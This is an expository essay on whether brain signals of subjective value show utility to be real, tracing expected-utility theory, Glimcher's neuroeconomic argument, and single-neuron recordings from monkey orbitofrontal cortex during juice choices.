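# Brain signals of subjective value as evidence that utility is real

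## Utility and its two readings

Utility, in economics and the philosophy of rational choice, is a number that a theorist assigns to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, but for most of its history nobody could check whether anything in the brain corresponds to these numbers. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have recorded from single brain cells in monkeys and scanned people's brains during choices, and they have found activity that rises or falls with how much the subject wants what is on offer. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, recounts how the field took shape at the turn of the century, when neuroscientists borrowed formal models from economics and psychology to frame their questions about decisions. Some neuroeconomists, most prominently Paul Glimcher, hold that the brain computes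 utility and that the recordings are evidence of it. Their critics reply that the activity only correlates with numbers that theorists work out from choices. The dispute is partly about the brain and partly about what utility was supposed to be.

### From preferences to numbers

Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think that someone who prefers tea to coffee judges tea to be more desirable, and that this judgement explains the person's choice. Many economists use "prefer" to mean only that the person chooses tea, or is disposed to.

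A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. If they are also transitive, then liking tea at least as well as coffee, and coffee at least as well as water, means she likes tea at least as well as water. When both conditions hold, a theorist can rank any finite set of options from worst to best and assign them numbers. Any numbers that preserve the ranking will do, so the scale is ordinal, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. The Mohs scale puts talc at 1 and topaz at 8 because topaz scratches talc, but putting topaz at 800 would preserve the order as long as harder minerals were numbered higher still.

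A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choice when the outcomes depend on chance. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. She most prefers to stay dry without an umbrella, then to stay dry while carrying one, and least prefers to get wet. If the outcomes are scored 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is better, because it yields a certain 5 while leaving it yields an average of 4. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 keep the same order, but now leaving the umbrella is better, with an average of 4.4 against a certain 4. Averages are therefore meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a scale on which they are is called cardinal.

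In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the sizes of differences in utility from preferences between lotteries, which are lists of prizes with known probabilities. They required these preferences to meet four conditions, or axioms. The first two are that preferences are complete and transitive. The third is continuity, which means that for any good, middling and bad prize, some lottery between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. The fourth is independence, which means that if a person likes one prize at least as well as another, swapping it in for the other in an otherwise unchanged lottery doesn't make the lottery worse for her. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected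 utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This is a representation theorem, a proof that a theorist can describe anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms as maximising some utility function. The proof doesn't require that the person ever calculates an average.

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Here are two sets of utilities that fit these preferences.

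| | 0-to-1 scale | 10-to-30 scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 |
| B | 0.6 | 22 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| 60% A, 40% C | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 |
| 50% A, 50% C | 0.5 | 20 |
| Gap from C to B ÷ gap from C to A | 0.6 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 |

On both scales, the 60% gamble has the same expected utility as B and an even gamble has less, because B lies six tenths of the way from C to A. Multiplying any number on the 0-to-1 scale by 20 and adding 10 gives the corresponding number on the other scale, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Expected utilities convert by the same formula, so both scales rank all lotteries over these prizes in the same order. Offering her more of these gambles would therefore not help to choose between the scales.

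Her choices rule out many possible utilities. For example, utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C have the right order, but they put B above the 60% gamble, and she is indifferent between the two. Her choices leave only the unit and the zero point open, so claims that depend on either have no content. "A is worth three times as much as C" is true on the 10-to-30 scale but meaningless on the other, where C is zero. Her choices also can't show whether she values A more than someone else does. Two people may agree on every gamble even though one would be delighted to get A and the other sees it only as the least bad option.

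### What the numbers might stand for

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to measure pleasure or happiness, and some nineteenth-century economists hoped to measure it directly. Later economists gave up on this and based the theory on preferences. The strictest version, revealed preference, relies only on observed choices. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, describes the result as a separation of economics from psychology.

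That left open whether the numbers stand for anything in the person beyond her preferences. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, sorts the answers by whether preferences explain utilities or the other way around. He writes mainly about degrees of belief, the other ingredient of the theory, but the division also applies to utility. On the constructivist reading, preferences come first and the utility function only summarizes them, so B gets 0.6 because she is indifferent between B and the 60% gamble. On the realist reading, utility is a quantity in the person that exists apart from her preferences and helps cause them, so she is indifferent because B is worth that much to her.

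The two readings of utility existed before they had names. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) separates two versions of expected-utility theory that people often treat as one. Daniel Bernoulli's version, from 1738, starts with utility. Read as psychology, it describes a chooser who works out the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each gamble, and takes the gamble with the largest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version starts with a ranking of gambles, and the chooser takes the one at the top. The theorist constructs a utility function only to represent that ranking, and the function plays no part in the decision. Moscati notes that the two functions can have different shapes for the same person.

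The arbitrary unit and zero don't refute realism about utility. Length is real, and we can measure it in metres or inches. Elliott makes the corresponding point about belief, that a realist needs to suppose only that the numbers capture the structure of something psychological, not that one set of numbers is correct. A realist about utility therefore doesn't have to find the number 0.6 or 22 in a person's head, but does have to find some state of the person in which B stands six tenths of the way from C to A, whatever the units.

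The readings also differ on people who break the axioms, as many do. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. For a constructivist, such a person has no expected-utility function, and the theorist must look for weaker axioms and a different way to summarise her preferences. A realist can maintain that she still has utilities but combines them with probabilities by some other rule.

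Economists mostly declined to take sides. In 1948 Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and added that the hypothesis does not depend on whether psychologists can find evidence of the calculation. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Friedman generalised this defence and repeated their example of an expert billiards player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly by eye and solves the equations in an instant. He does none of this, but the predictions succeed because he would not be an expert unless he somehow reached nearly the same result. Friedman added that the leaves of a tree lie as if each one were seeking the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours.

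The "as if" defence, which people often cite in support of the constructivist reading, is a claim about how to test a theory and does not address what goes on inside the chooser. Friedman's own examples show that a successful "as if" model may or may not have a hidden quantity behind it. Something in the billiards player's nervous system gets the cue to the right spot, and a physiologist could reasonably ask what it is and whether it tracks angles and speeds. For the leaves, Friedman favoured a simpler explanation, that they grow where the light is, and in that explanation nothing seeks or maximises anything. Glimcher's answer to Friedman is that there is a hidden quantity behind choice, and that the brain computes it.

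Observing more choices will not settle which reading of utility is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Reality Condition" for the step from "a theorist can represent this person with a utility function" to "this person has one", and several philosophers have objected that this step needs its own argument. Elliott's paper shows how to construct cases that cause the problem. For example, one person might take a 60% chance at face value and weight the prize by 0.6. Another might perceive every probability as its square, so that 60% registers as 0.36, but have an attitude to risk that takes the square root before weighting the prize, which turns 0.36 back into 0.6. If the two have the same utilities, they will agree on every possible gamble. A third person might make the same choices from a memorised ranking, with no quantities involved. The constructivist sees no difference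 here worth arguing about, whereas the realist thinks there is one, even though choices cannot reveal it.

Moscati thinks introspection counts against the realist, since nobody notices multiplying utilities by probabilities, and most people are poor at much easier sums. He regards the claim that people do this arithmetic unconsciously as a roundabout way of saying that they choose as if they did it, because the only support left is that the model fits their choices. He would be right if choices and introspection were the only possible evidence, but brain recordings are another kind.

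### Looking inside the head

Neuroscientists had a simple reason to expect the brain to represent value. In *Representations of Value in the Brain*, Stott and Redish (2015) reason that in economic models a chooser compares all options on one scale of value, and that decisions arise from computations in the nervous system, so the nervous system should contain a representation of value. They call the single scale a common currency because it lets a chooser compare things as unlike as juice, money and an hour's wait. This is a good reason to search for such a representation, but the argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes the realist reading, that the chooser uses a single scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that consistent choices fit one.

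The search has centred on a few brain regions. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is on the underside of the frontal lobe, just behind the eye sockets, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is next to it, towards the midline. The two overlap, and Stott and Redish warn that some papers use the names interchangeably. The striatum lies deeper and is the main entry point to the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures that form a loop with the cortex. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, receives dense input from cells that release dopamine, and researchers think this input drives learning from reward. All these regions respond to rewards and to cues that predict them.

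Most of the evidence comes from two measurements. The more direct is a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it emits per second, which experimenters record with a fine electrode beside the cell. The recording is precise to about a thousandth of a second, but it usually covers only some hundreds of cells out of many millions. The subjects are nearly always animals because the electrode has to go into the brain. A cell's response to the same offer also varies from one trial to the next, so experimenters average over many trials.

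Studies of subjective value in people usually use functional MRI, which records the BOLD signal, a change in the oxygenation of the blood. Active tissue receives more oxygen than it uses, and the scanner detects the resulting change. The signal is indirect and slow, peaking about five seconds after the neural activity that causes it. Each point in the image combines the signal from a few cubic millimetres of tissue, which in the cortex contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of them fired faster for a better option and the other half slower, the image might show no difference between the options.

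Neither instrument measures utility directly. The experimenter first offers the subject many choices and uses them to estimate how much each option is worth to that subject, which neuroeconomists call its subjective value. The experimenter then looks for brain activity that varies with this value. Suppose a cell fired 10 times a second when the person in the earlier example was offered C, 22 times for B and 30 times for A. Its firing rate would match her preferences in both order and spacing, and would also have its own unit and zero, which her choices could never supply. If it fired 10, 15 and 30 times instead, it would match only the order. Even a perfect match would not satisfy a constructivist, because the subjective values were inferred from her choices to begin with, and a cell's activity might vary with a preference without helping to produce it.

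## Glimcher's argument that the brain computes utility

Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist at New York University, has made the fullest case that value-related brain activity helps to produce preferences rather than merely accompanying them. He set it out in *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011) and in papers before and after it. He starts from Friedman's "as if". On what Glimcher calls a soft theory, people choose as if they maximised some quantity, and the only test is how well the theory predicts their choices. On a hard theory, people choose as they do because their brains compare the options on some neural quantity and take the option with the most of it. *[REVIEW] Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as "a hard theory of 'because'".

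A hard theory can fail in more ways than a soft one. If a soft theory predicted every choice a monkey made between two juices, Friedman would ask nothing more of it. The hard version of the same theory would still be false if no activity in the monkey's brain matched the theory's ranking of the juices, or if experimenters could silence the matching activity without changing the monkey's choices.

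Glimcher, Dorris and Bayer (2005), in *Physiological utility theory and the neuroeconomics of choice*, explained why the extra risk might be worth taking. Economists had responded to findings like Allais's either by limiting the scope of expected-utility theory or by describing what people do instead. The three neuroscientists thought both responses were fruitful but that the field still lacked a clear programme, and they proposed to build one on physiology.

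Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, a neurobiologist known for his recordings from the monkey OFC, has made a more modest argument that he calls the syllogism of neuroeconomics. Neural data can lead to better psychological theories, and better psychological theories can lead to better economic models, so neuroscience can in principle contribute to economics. He considers it an empirical question whether it will. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since economists may not be able to use the improvements that neuroscience brings to psychology. But even if the syllogism is sound, it does not require utility to be real, so Glimcher's stronger conclusion needs more support. Proof that the brain contains no value signal would also improve psychology, and might improve economics too.

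### From "as if" to "because"

Glimcher's argument has four premises:

1. Anyone whose choices are consistent behaves as if she gave each option a number and took the option with the highest.
2. All behaviour comes from neural activity, so if she does choose by comparing values, some neural activity must carry them.
3. Activity in certain brain regions rises and falls with subjective value, and predicts choice.
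4. Other circuits compare these levels of activity and select the option with the highest.

He concludes that she takes an option because the activity for it is higher than the activity for the others.

Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, trace the argument's starting point to the economist Paul Samuelson's work on consistent choice in the 1930s. They call neuroeconomists' use of that work "a very literal and mechanistic reinterpretation", which is fair, because Samuelson wanted economists to be able to work from choices alone. His result, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is not evidence that the brain contains utility values.

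Few neuroscientists would dispute that behaviour comes from neural activity, but this does not establish that the brain computes utility. Someone who chooses from a memorised ranking also relies on her neurons, yet none of them need encode a value. The argument therefore depends on evidence that neurons carry value signals and that the brain compares them.

Wu and Glimcher cite recordings and brain scans that locate the signal in the striatum, vmPFC and OFC. They add that activity there predicts choices even when the choices are inconsistent. Glimcher's best example of the comparison is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Its cells form a map of the places the eyes could move to. When a monkey can look at either of two targets, a "hill" of activity builds up at each target's place on the map. At some point the taller hill grows into a burst that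 suppresses the other, and the eyes move to its target. Neuroscientists call this process winner-take-all, and it is a physical way of picking the largest number from a list.

It is unclear how far the example generalises. A commenter under the LessWrong summary objected that Glimcher relies heavily on studies of eye movements. The possible targets of an eye movement can be laid out on a map, but nobody has such a map for jobs or houses. In Padoa-Schioppa's model, the OFC and vmPFC compare the goods themselves before the brain plans a movement, which avoids this difficulty. A realist about utility can accept either model, since in both, values exist before the choice and cause it.

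### The parallel with brightness

Glimcher's precedent for turning an "as if" theory into a "because" theory comes from vision research. Two lights of the same physical intensity can look unequally bright if their wavelengths differ, so brightness depends on the viewer as well as the light. Researchers can ask people which of two lights looks brighter, much as economists watch which of two options people choose, and use the answers to plot how sensitive people are to each wavelength. In dim light, this curve matches the one chemists get by measuring how strongly rhodopsin, a pigment in the retina, absorbs each wavelength. The curve inferred from people's judgements therefore has a physical basis, and Glimcher expects utility to have one too.

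The match is impressive partly because chemists can measure the pigment without asking anyone what looks bright. Neuroeconomists have no such independent check, because they need people's choices to estimate the values they look for in the brain. Rhodopsin's causal role is also much clearer, since in dim light people see only by the light that this pigment absorbs.

The rhodopsin result explains why two lights look equally bright, since both have the same effect on the pigment, but it does not show that any part of the brain represents brightness as a number. Similarly, discovering a mechanism that explains why someone is indifferent between two options would be a large step, but the mechanism might not contain a utility for each option.

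Glimcher also uses vision and the other senses to explain the shape of utility. Wu and Glimcher note that the brain's response to a stimulus such as sugar usually grows more slowly than the stimulus itself, and economists draw utility curves with the same bend. If a monkey's response to juice were the square root of the amount, for example, 25 millilitres would produce a response of 5 and 100 millilitres a response of 10. An even chance of 100 millilitres or nothing would then produce an average response of 5, so a monkey that maximised its average response would be indifferent between this gamble and a certain 25 millilitres, although the gamble yields 50 millilitres on average. An economist would call the monkey risk-averse, and the cause would be how its senses register juice. People have no sense organ for money, however, and the LessWrong summary lists how the brain represents money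 among the book's unanswered questions.

### A value in impulses per second

Wu and Glimcher define subjective value as a real number between 0 and 1,000, the range of firing rates a neuron can physically reach. An option's mean subjective value is the mean firing rate of a particular population of neurons, which they take to be proportional to the BOLD signal. Other neuroeconomists use "subjective value" for the estimate they derive from choices, so it is clearer to call Glimcher's quantity the neural value signal.

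This definition makes the signal different from utility. If a group of cells fires 40 times a second for juice and 20 times for water, the first rate really is twice the second, whereas ratios of utilities mean nothing. Wu and Glimcher accept the consequence, which is that neural measurements "cannot be measurements of utility itself". They look instead for a signal related to expected utility by a straight line, so that

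firing rate = a + b × utility

with a and b fixed for each group of cells. The imaginary cell that fired 10, 22 and 30 times a second for C, B and A fits this formula on the 0-to-1 scale, with a = 10 and b = 20. Where a theory of choice supplies only a ranking, they ask only that the signal give the same ranking.

"The brain computes utility" is therefore shorthand for Glimcher's more careful claim that the brain computes a physical quantity, which utility describes on an arbitrary scale. This is a realist reading of utility.

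Wu and Glimcher also expect the signal to agree with choice, allowing for chance variation, even when the choices violate utility theory. They base this on the signal's causal relation to action. The expectation is reasonable only if they first identify the signal by something other than its agreement with choice. If "value signal" means whatever activity predicts choice, the signal agrees with choice by definition and the hard theory is empty. The theory can be wrong only if the term refers to something specified in advance, such as the firing rate of a population that experimenters have already identified.

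### Where Glimcher leaves the classical theory

In expected-utility theory, an outcome has the same utility whatever the person was expecting. Glimcher thinks the brain does not work like this, and that it registers outcomes as better or worse than a reference point. He traces this partly to how the brain learns values. In the standard model, which computer scientists developed and neuroscientists later applied to cells that release dopamine, each new experience changes an expectation by a fraction of the surprise:

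new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An animal that gets 6 drops of juice has a surprise of −4 if it expected 10 drops and +4 if it expected 2. The same amount of juice can therefore produce learning signals of opposite sign. According to the LessWrong summary, the book presents the brain's lack of any absolute measure as one of the central findings of neuroeconomics.

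Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, describes an experiment in which people's bids for snacks depended on what they had recently been bidding on. Hungry volunteers stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then spent 300 trials bidding only on ten snacks they valued highly, or only on ten they valued little. When all 30 snacks came back without warning, those who had been bidding on high-value snacks offered less than before, and those who had been bidding on low-value snacks offered more. The shift wore off over about 45 trials. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a person has one stable value for a chocolate bar, because the bar and the person's tastes were the same throughout.

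Glimcher also departs from the classical theory by treating choice as noisy. Firing rates vary from moment to moment, so a slightly worse option will sometimes have the higher rate and be chosen. Economists already had random utility models, in which each option's utility fluctuates and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest utility at the time. They introduced the randomness largely for statistical convenience, but Glimcher thinks it physically exists in the brain.

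Random variation can't explain every inconsistency. In another of Glimcher's examples, someone offered a sure $3, a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $3 takes the sure $3, but takes the 50% chance of $10 when the 50% chance of $3 is removed, even though that option is plainly worse than the sure $3. Glimcher attributes such effects to divisive normalisation, in which the brain divides its response to each option by a total that includes its responses to the others. He argues that this is efficient because it reserves precision for the values a chooser is most likely to meet. An adult eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day and the brain uses about 400 of them, so a brain that was ten times as precise and used ten times as much energy would need another 3,600. A few inconsistent choices may be a smaller burden than finding that much more food.

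This view seems to conflict with Wu and Glimcher's chapter of four years earlier. They called it critical that activity for an option in the valuation regions does not depend on the other options available. *Efficiently irrational* describes that activity as changing with the other options. The two could be reconciled if the other options have their effect later, in the circuits that compare options, but Glimcher also cites evidence that cells in the OFC adjust to the range of rewards an animal has been encountering.

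The departures also weaken the argument's first premise. Samuelson's result applies only to consistent choosers, and Glimcher holds that people are systematically inconsistent. The case for a value signal therefore has to rest on the neural evidence alone.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) offers a way to accept a value signal in the brain without assuming that preferences are consistent, by separating two kinds of common currency. An axiomatic currency is a scale that a theorist constructs to summarise preferences, so it exists only if the preferences obey the axioms. A mechanistic currency is a scale in the chooser's head that generates preferences, and those preferences can be inconsistent.

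In Sripada's example, people choose about equally often between two job candidates, one with the better personality and one with the better work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first roughly halves the first one's share and leaves the second's unchanged. In the model he favours, the chooser's attention moves between personality and work ethic, and evidence for each candidate builds up on a common scale until one reaches a threshold. Whenever attention falls on personality, the two similar candidates split the gains. No fixed utility function produces this pattern, but a value scale inside the chooser can. This keeps Glimcher's mechanism viable but separates it further from the utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

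Colin Camerer, an economist and prominent neuroeconomist, reached a similar position in *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2013). He calls the book important and approves of its plan to link economic, psychological and neural explanations, as vision scientists have done. He finds the neural evidence "quite strong" that people learn values from errors in their predictions, and that a simple process of valuing and comparing corresponds to random utility, with normalisation making choices depend on the menu. The quantity he endorses is therefore noisy and menu-dependent. He also says that evidence is growing quickly for the patterns that behavioural economists had proposed as corrections to the classical theory.

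### How else could anyone choose?

A separate argument for a common scale, which does not depend on brain recordings, is that people regularly choose between things as different as food, safety, money and free time. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, start from the economists' idea that people choose as if they placed all rewards on one scale, and report that a few brain areas, chiefly part of the vmPFC, appear to do so. Sripada restates the theoretical argument, calling it "How else?". He argues that if the brain did not convert goods to a common value, it would need a record of how much of each good is worth giving up for every other good, and that this record would quickly become unmanageable.

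To compare 100 goods, a brain that stored a separate exchange rate for each pair would need 4,950 rates, while a brain with a common scale would need only 100 values. The advantage of a common scale is proportionally larger when circumstances change. If one food stops being nourishing, a brain with a common scale has to lower one value, while a brain that stores exchange rates has to revise 99 of them. Real trade-offs also depend on how much of each good a person already has, which makes a table of rates still more cumbersome.

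The usefulness of a common scale is a reason to expect one, but evolution doesn't always produce the most efficient design. The comparison with a full table of exchange rates is also a little unfair, because nobody proposes that the brain stores one. The serious alternatives are rules of thumb that let people choose without working out what each option is worth. People may also be poor at trading off goods they have never had to compare, in which case there is less for a common scale to explain.

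A constructivist need not accept the argument either. If a person's exchange rates between goods are consistent with one another, a theorist can construct a common scale by measuring every good in units of one of them, such as money, whether or not the brain does the same.

Sripada avoids this by making the claim empirical. He holds that a common currency exists only if the chooser places options on a single continuous dimension that represents how much better one is than another, and if those positions influence the choice. A mental ranking would not count, and he accepts that the claim is false wherever good evidence shows that people choose by ranks or fixed rules.

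### What the evidence has to show

The five conditions below draw on Wu and Glimcher's definition of the signal, Sripada's account of a common currency, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and two papers on the limits of the imaging evidence. No single author lists all five.

1. **The activity follows preference and not mere quantity.** Three drops of juice are more than one, so a cell that fires more for three drops may only be registering the amount. The better test uses a monkey that prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of water. A value signal should be stronger for the single drop, and should differ in a monkey with different tastes.

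2. **One scale serves unlike goods.** Options that a person wants equally should produce equal activity, whether they are food or money. It is not enough that both activate the same region. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* makes this point about several imaging studies, whose overlapping responses to different goods are compatible with a common scale but don't prove one. The region could contain separate cells for food and money, each with its own scale. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown accept that the vmPFC, OFC and striatum track the value of many kinds of reward, but they doubt that people compare everything in a common currency.

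3. **Attention, identity or movement does not explain the activity better.** A large reward attracts more attention than a small one, so activity that follows attention will look like value in any experiment that uses only rewards. Losses help to separate the two, because a heavy loss attracts attention and has low value. Experimenters also have to rule out cells that respond to a particular good, such as grape juice, or to the movement the animal is about to make.

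4. **Changing the activity changes choice as predicted.** If the signal helps cause choice, then raising it for one option should make people or animals choose that option more often, and by about as much as a matching improvement in the offer would. Merely disrupting choice proves less, since damage to the eyes would do that too.

5. **The numbers have the structure that utility requires.** For the person who was indifferent between B and the 60% gamble, the two should produce equal activity, six tenths of the way from the level for C to the level for A. These relations should also hold when other options join the menu. Wu and Glimcher mention an experiment that tested neural data against axioms in this way, in which activity in the ventral striatum met the conditions for a signal of surprise about reward. That is a test of how values are learned, and a value signal for options would need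 a test of its own.

A signal could meet the first four conditions but fail the fifth. It would then be a real quantity that helps cause choice, as Glimcher's "because" claim requires, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would not describe it. Reference points and menu effects make this a real possibility. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that economists should base their theory on any neural notion of utility.

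## Recordings from single neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys are the main evidence for Glimcher's third premise, that activity in certain brain regions rises and falls with subjective value. His laboratory made some of the earliest, working in the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, before the field turned to the OFC.

### Value or attention in the parietal cortex

Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, recorded from cells that fire before a monkey moves its eyes to a particular place. The cells fired more when the monkey could expect more juice for looking there, or had a higher chance of getting it, even though the eye movement was the same.

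In *Activity in posterior parietal cortex is correlated with the relative subjective desirability of action* (2004), Michael Dorris and Glimcher then had monkeys play a game against a computer. One option gave a guaranteed reward, and the other gave a larger one unless the computer checked on the monkey. Once such a game settles down, the two options must be about equally attractive, because otherwise the player would switch to the better one. When the experimenters changed the rewards so that the monkeys took the risky option more or less often, the cells' firing hardly changed. Dorris and Glimcher concluded that the firing reflected how desirable one option was relative to the other.

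The neuroscientist John Maunsell objected in 2004 that the cells might be tracking attention rather than value, since parietal cells also respond to attention. Padoa-Schioppa (2011), in *Neurobiology of economic choice*, points to recordings by Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson in which the size of the expected reward affected both the brain's movement areas and the electrical activity of the monkeys' muscles. Since muscles don't make choices, activity can vary strongly with value without contributing to the decision. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, say that the dispute faded without anyone resolving the problems behind it.

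### An exchange rate between juices

The OFC seemed a better place to look because few of its cells respond to where an offer appears or which way the eyes move. *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reports the experiment that made the OFC the centre of the field. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts by looking at one of two offers on a screen. Each offer was a set of squares, with the colour showing the type of juice and the number of squares showing the amount.

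Suppose a monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice when the amounts are equal. The experimenter keeps offering one drop of grape against more and more apple. The monkey seldom chooses the apple when offered two drops of it, chooses it about half the time at three drops, and nearly always at six. It is indifferent at three drops, so one drop of grape is worth three of apple. Experimenters find this point by fitting an S-shaped curve to the percentage of apple choices and reading off where it crosses 50%, which need not be at a whole number of drops. In one session that Padoa-Schioppa shows, one drop of grape juice was worth 4.1 drops of peppermint tea. This ratio varies between monkeys and with thirst, so experimenters measure it while they record from neurons.

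Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared the cells' firing with values calculated from the exchange rate and found three types of cell. An offer value cell follows the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. A chosen value cell follows the value of whatever the monkey takes. A chosen juice cell, which the 2006 paper calls a taste cell, fires at one level when the monkey takes a particular juice and at another when it doesn't, regardless of the amount. The table shows what each type would follow for the monkey above, with values in drops of apple juice.

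| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell (grape) | Offer value cell (apple) | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell (grape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | grape | 3 | 2 | 3 | on |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 3 | 6 | 6 | off |
| 2 grape or 2 apple | grape | 6 | 2 | 6 | on |

A chosen value cell fires at the same rate for six drops of apple juice as for two of grape. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) also explains the finding with this example. A cell that responded to the amount of liquid would fire three times as much above its baseline for the apple juice, and a cell that responded to flavour would not vary its firing with the amount. Chosen value cells therefore follow preference rather than quantity, which is the first condition a value signal has to meet.

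Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from 931 cells, of which 505, or 54%, changed their firing with the offer. Fewer than 5% changed it with the side on which an offer appeared or the direction of the eye movement. They classified 1,379 responses, each the activity of one cell during one stretch of the trial, so the same cell could count more than once. For one chosen value response, a straight line accounted for 86% of the variation in firing. That is a very good fit, but it is one example, and scientists tend to publish their clearest examples.

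More importantly, *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that the three variables explained the whole set of responses significantly better than many others, including the value of the unchosen juice, the difference between the two values and their total. The classification therefore does more than label cells that happened to correlate with value.

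Offer value cells are harder to interpret than chosen value cells. Within a session, the value of the apple juice on offer is proportional to its amount, so a cell that tracked only the amount would respond the same way. The activity of an offer value cell for apple juice also doesn't vary with the grape juice on offer, so the cell can't by itself place the two juices on one scale.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* treats offer values as the input to the decision, and the chosen juice and its value as the output. On this account, the cells that most clearly put both juices on one scale reflect a choice already made, whereas a realist about utility needs a common scale that helps to produce the choice. One can reply that the brain must have converted the juices to common units at some point to represent the chosen value that way, but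 it could have done so after choosing. The 2006 recordings cannot settle the order of events. The experiments that bear on this question change the neurons' activity, for example by electrically stimulating the OFC.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) later found, in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, that a cell's response to one juice did not depend on which other juice the monkey could have instead. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes cells in which the slope of firing rate against value changes with the range of values on offer, which makes it harder to read the firing rates as fixed values.

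### Other goods, other species and other regions

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which OFC activity also reflected the trade-off between the amount of juice and the delay or effort involved in getting it. Karli Watson and Michael Platt let male macaques choose between a drink alone and a different amount of juice together with a picture of another monkey. The males gave up some juice to see pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of OFC cells reflected the value implied by this trade-off. Juice and pictures are very different sensory stimuli, so this is better evidence of a common scale than a comparison of two juices.

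The evidence from rats is less consistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that different groups of cells in the rat OFC respond to the quantity of food and to the delay before it arrives, and that many cells respond to location. They suggest that the rat OFC may not correspond well to the monkey region of the same name. Yet *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019) found that, in rats, the OFC cells that project to the striatum carry a sustained signal of integrated value. Rats may combine the attributes in some cells and keep them separate in others, and earlier recordings may have mixed the two types.

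Nobody yet knows where the brain computes the offer values. For food and drink, an obvious candidate is the gustatory cortex, which processes taste and passes information to the OFC. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports recordings from this region in male monkeys choosing between juices. As a population, the cells represented the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the chosen juice. Signals of chosen value are therefore not unique to the OFC, and finding one in a region does not establish that the region computes value.

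### Bundles and indifference curves

Economists often study choices between bundles, such as a meal with more steak and fewer vegetables or one with less steak and more vegetables. An indifference curve connects all the bundles that a person likes equally. The person prefers any bundle on a higher curve to one on a lower curve, even if it contains less of one ingredient. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, tested whether the firing of OFC cells follows these curves. A cell that did so would fire equally for all the bundles on one curve and at a different rate for bundles on the next.

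Monkeys chose between two bundles of the same two drinks in different amounts. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape, so 0.3 ml of grape made up for 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. Neurons fired similarly for the two bundles, although one contained 0.2 ml more liquid. The experimenters found 545 such points of indifference and drew 30 curves through them.

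The experimenters first paired each bundle with a worthless alternative. A cell counted as following preference if it passed three statistical tests, which together required its firing to change steadily from one indifference curve to the next but not significantly along a curve. Of 325 cells that were active during the task, 139 (43%) passed. When both bundles had value, 152 of 391 cells (39%) passed. Another 68 of the 325 changed their firing along the curves as well as between them, so they were sensitive to the mixture and not only to how much the monkey liked it.

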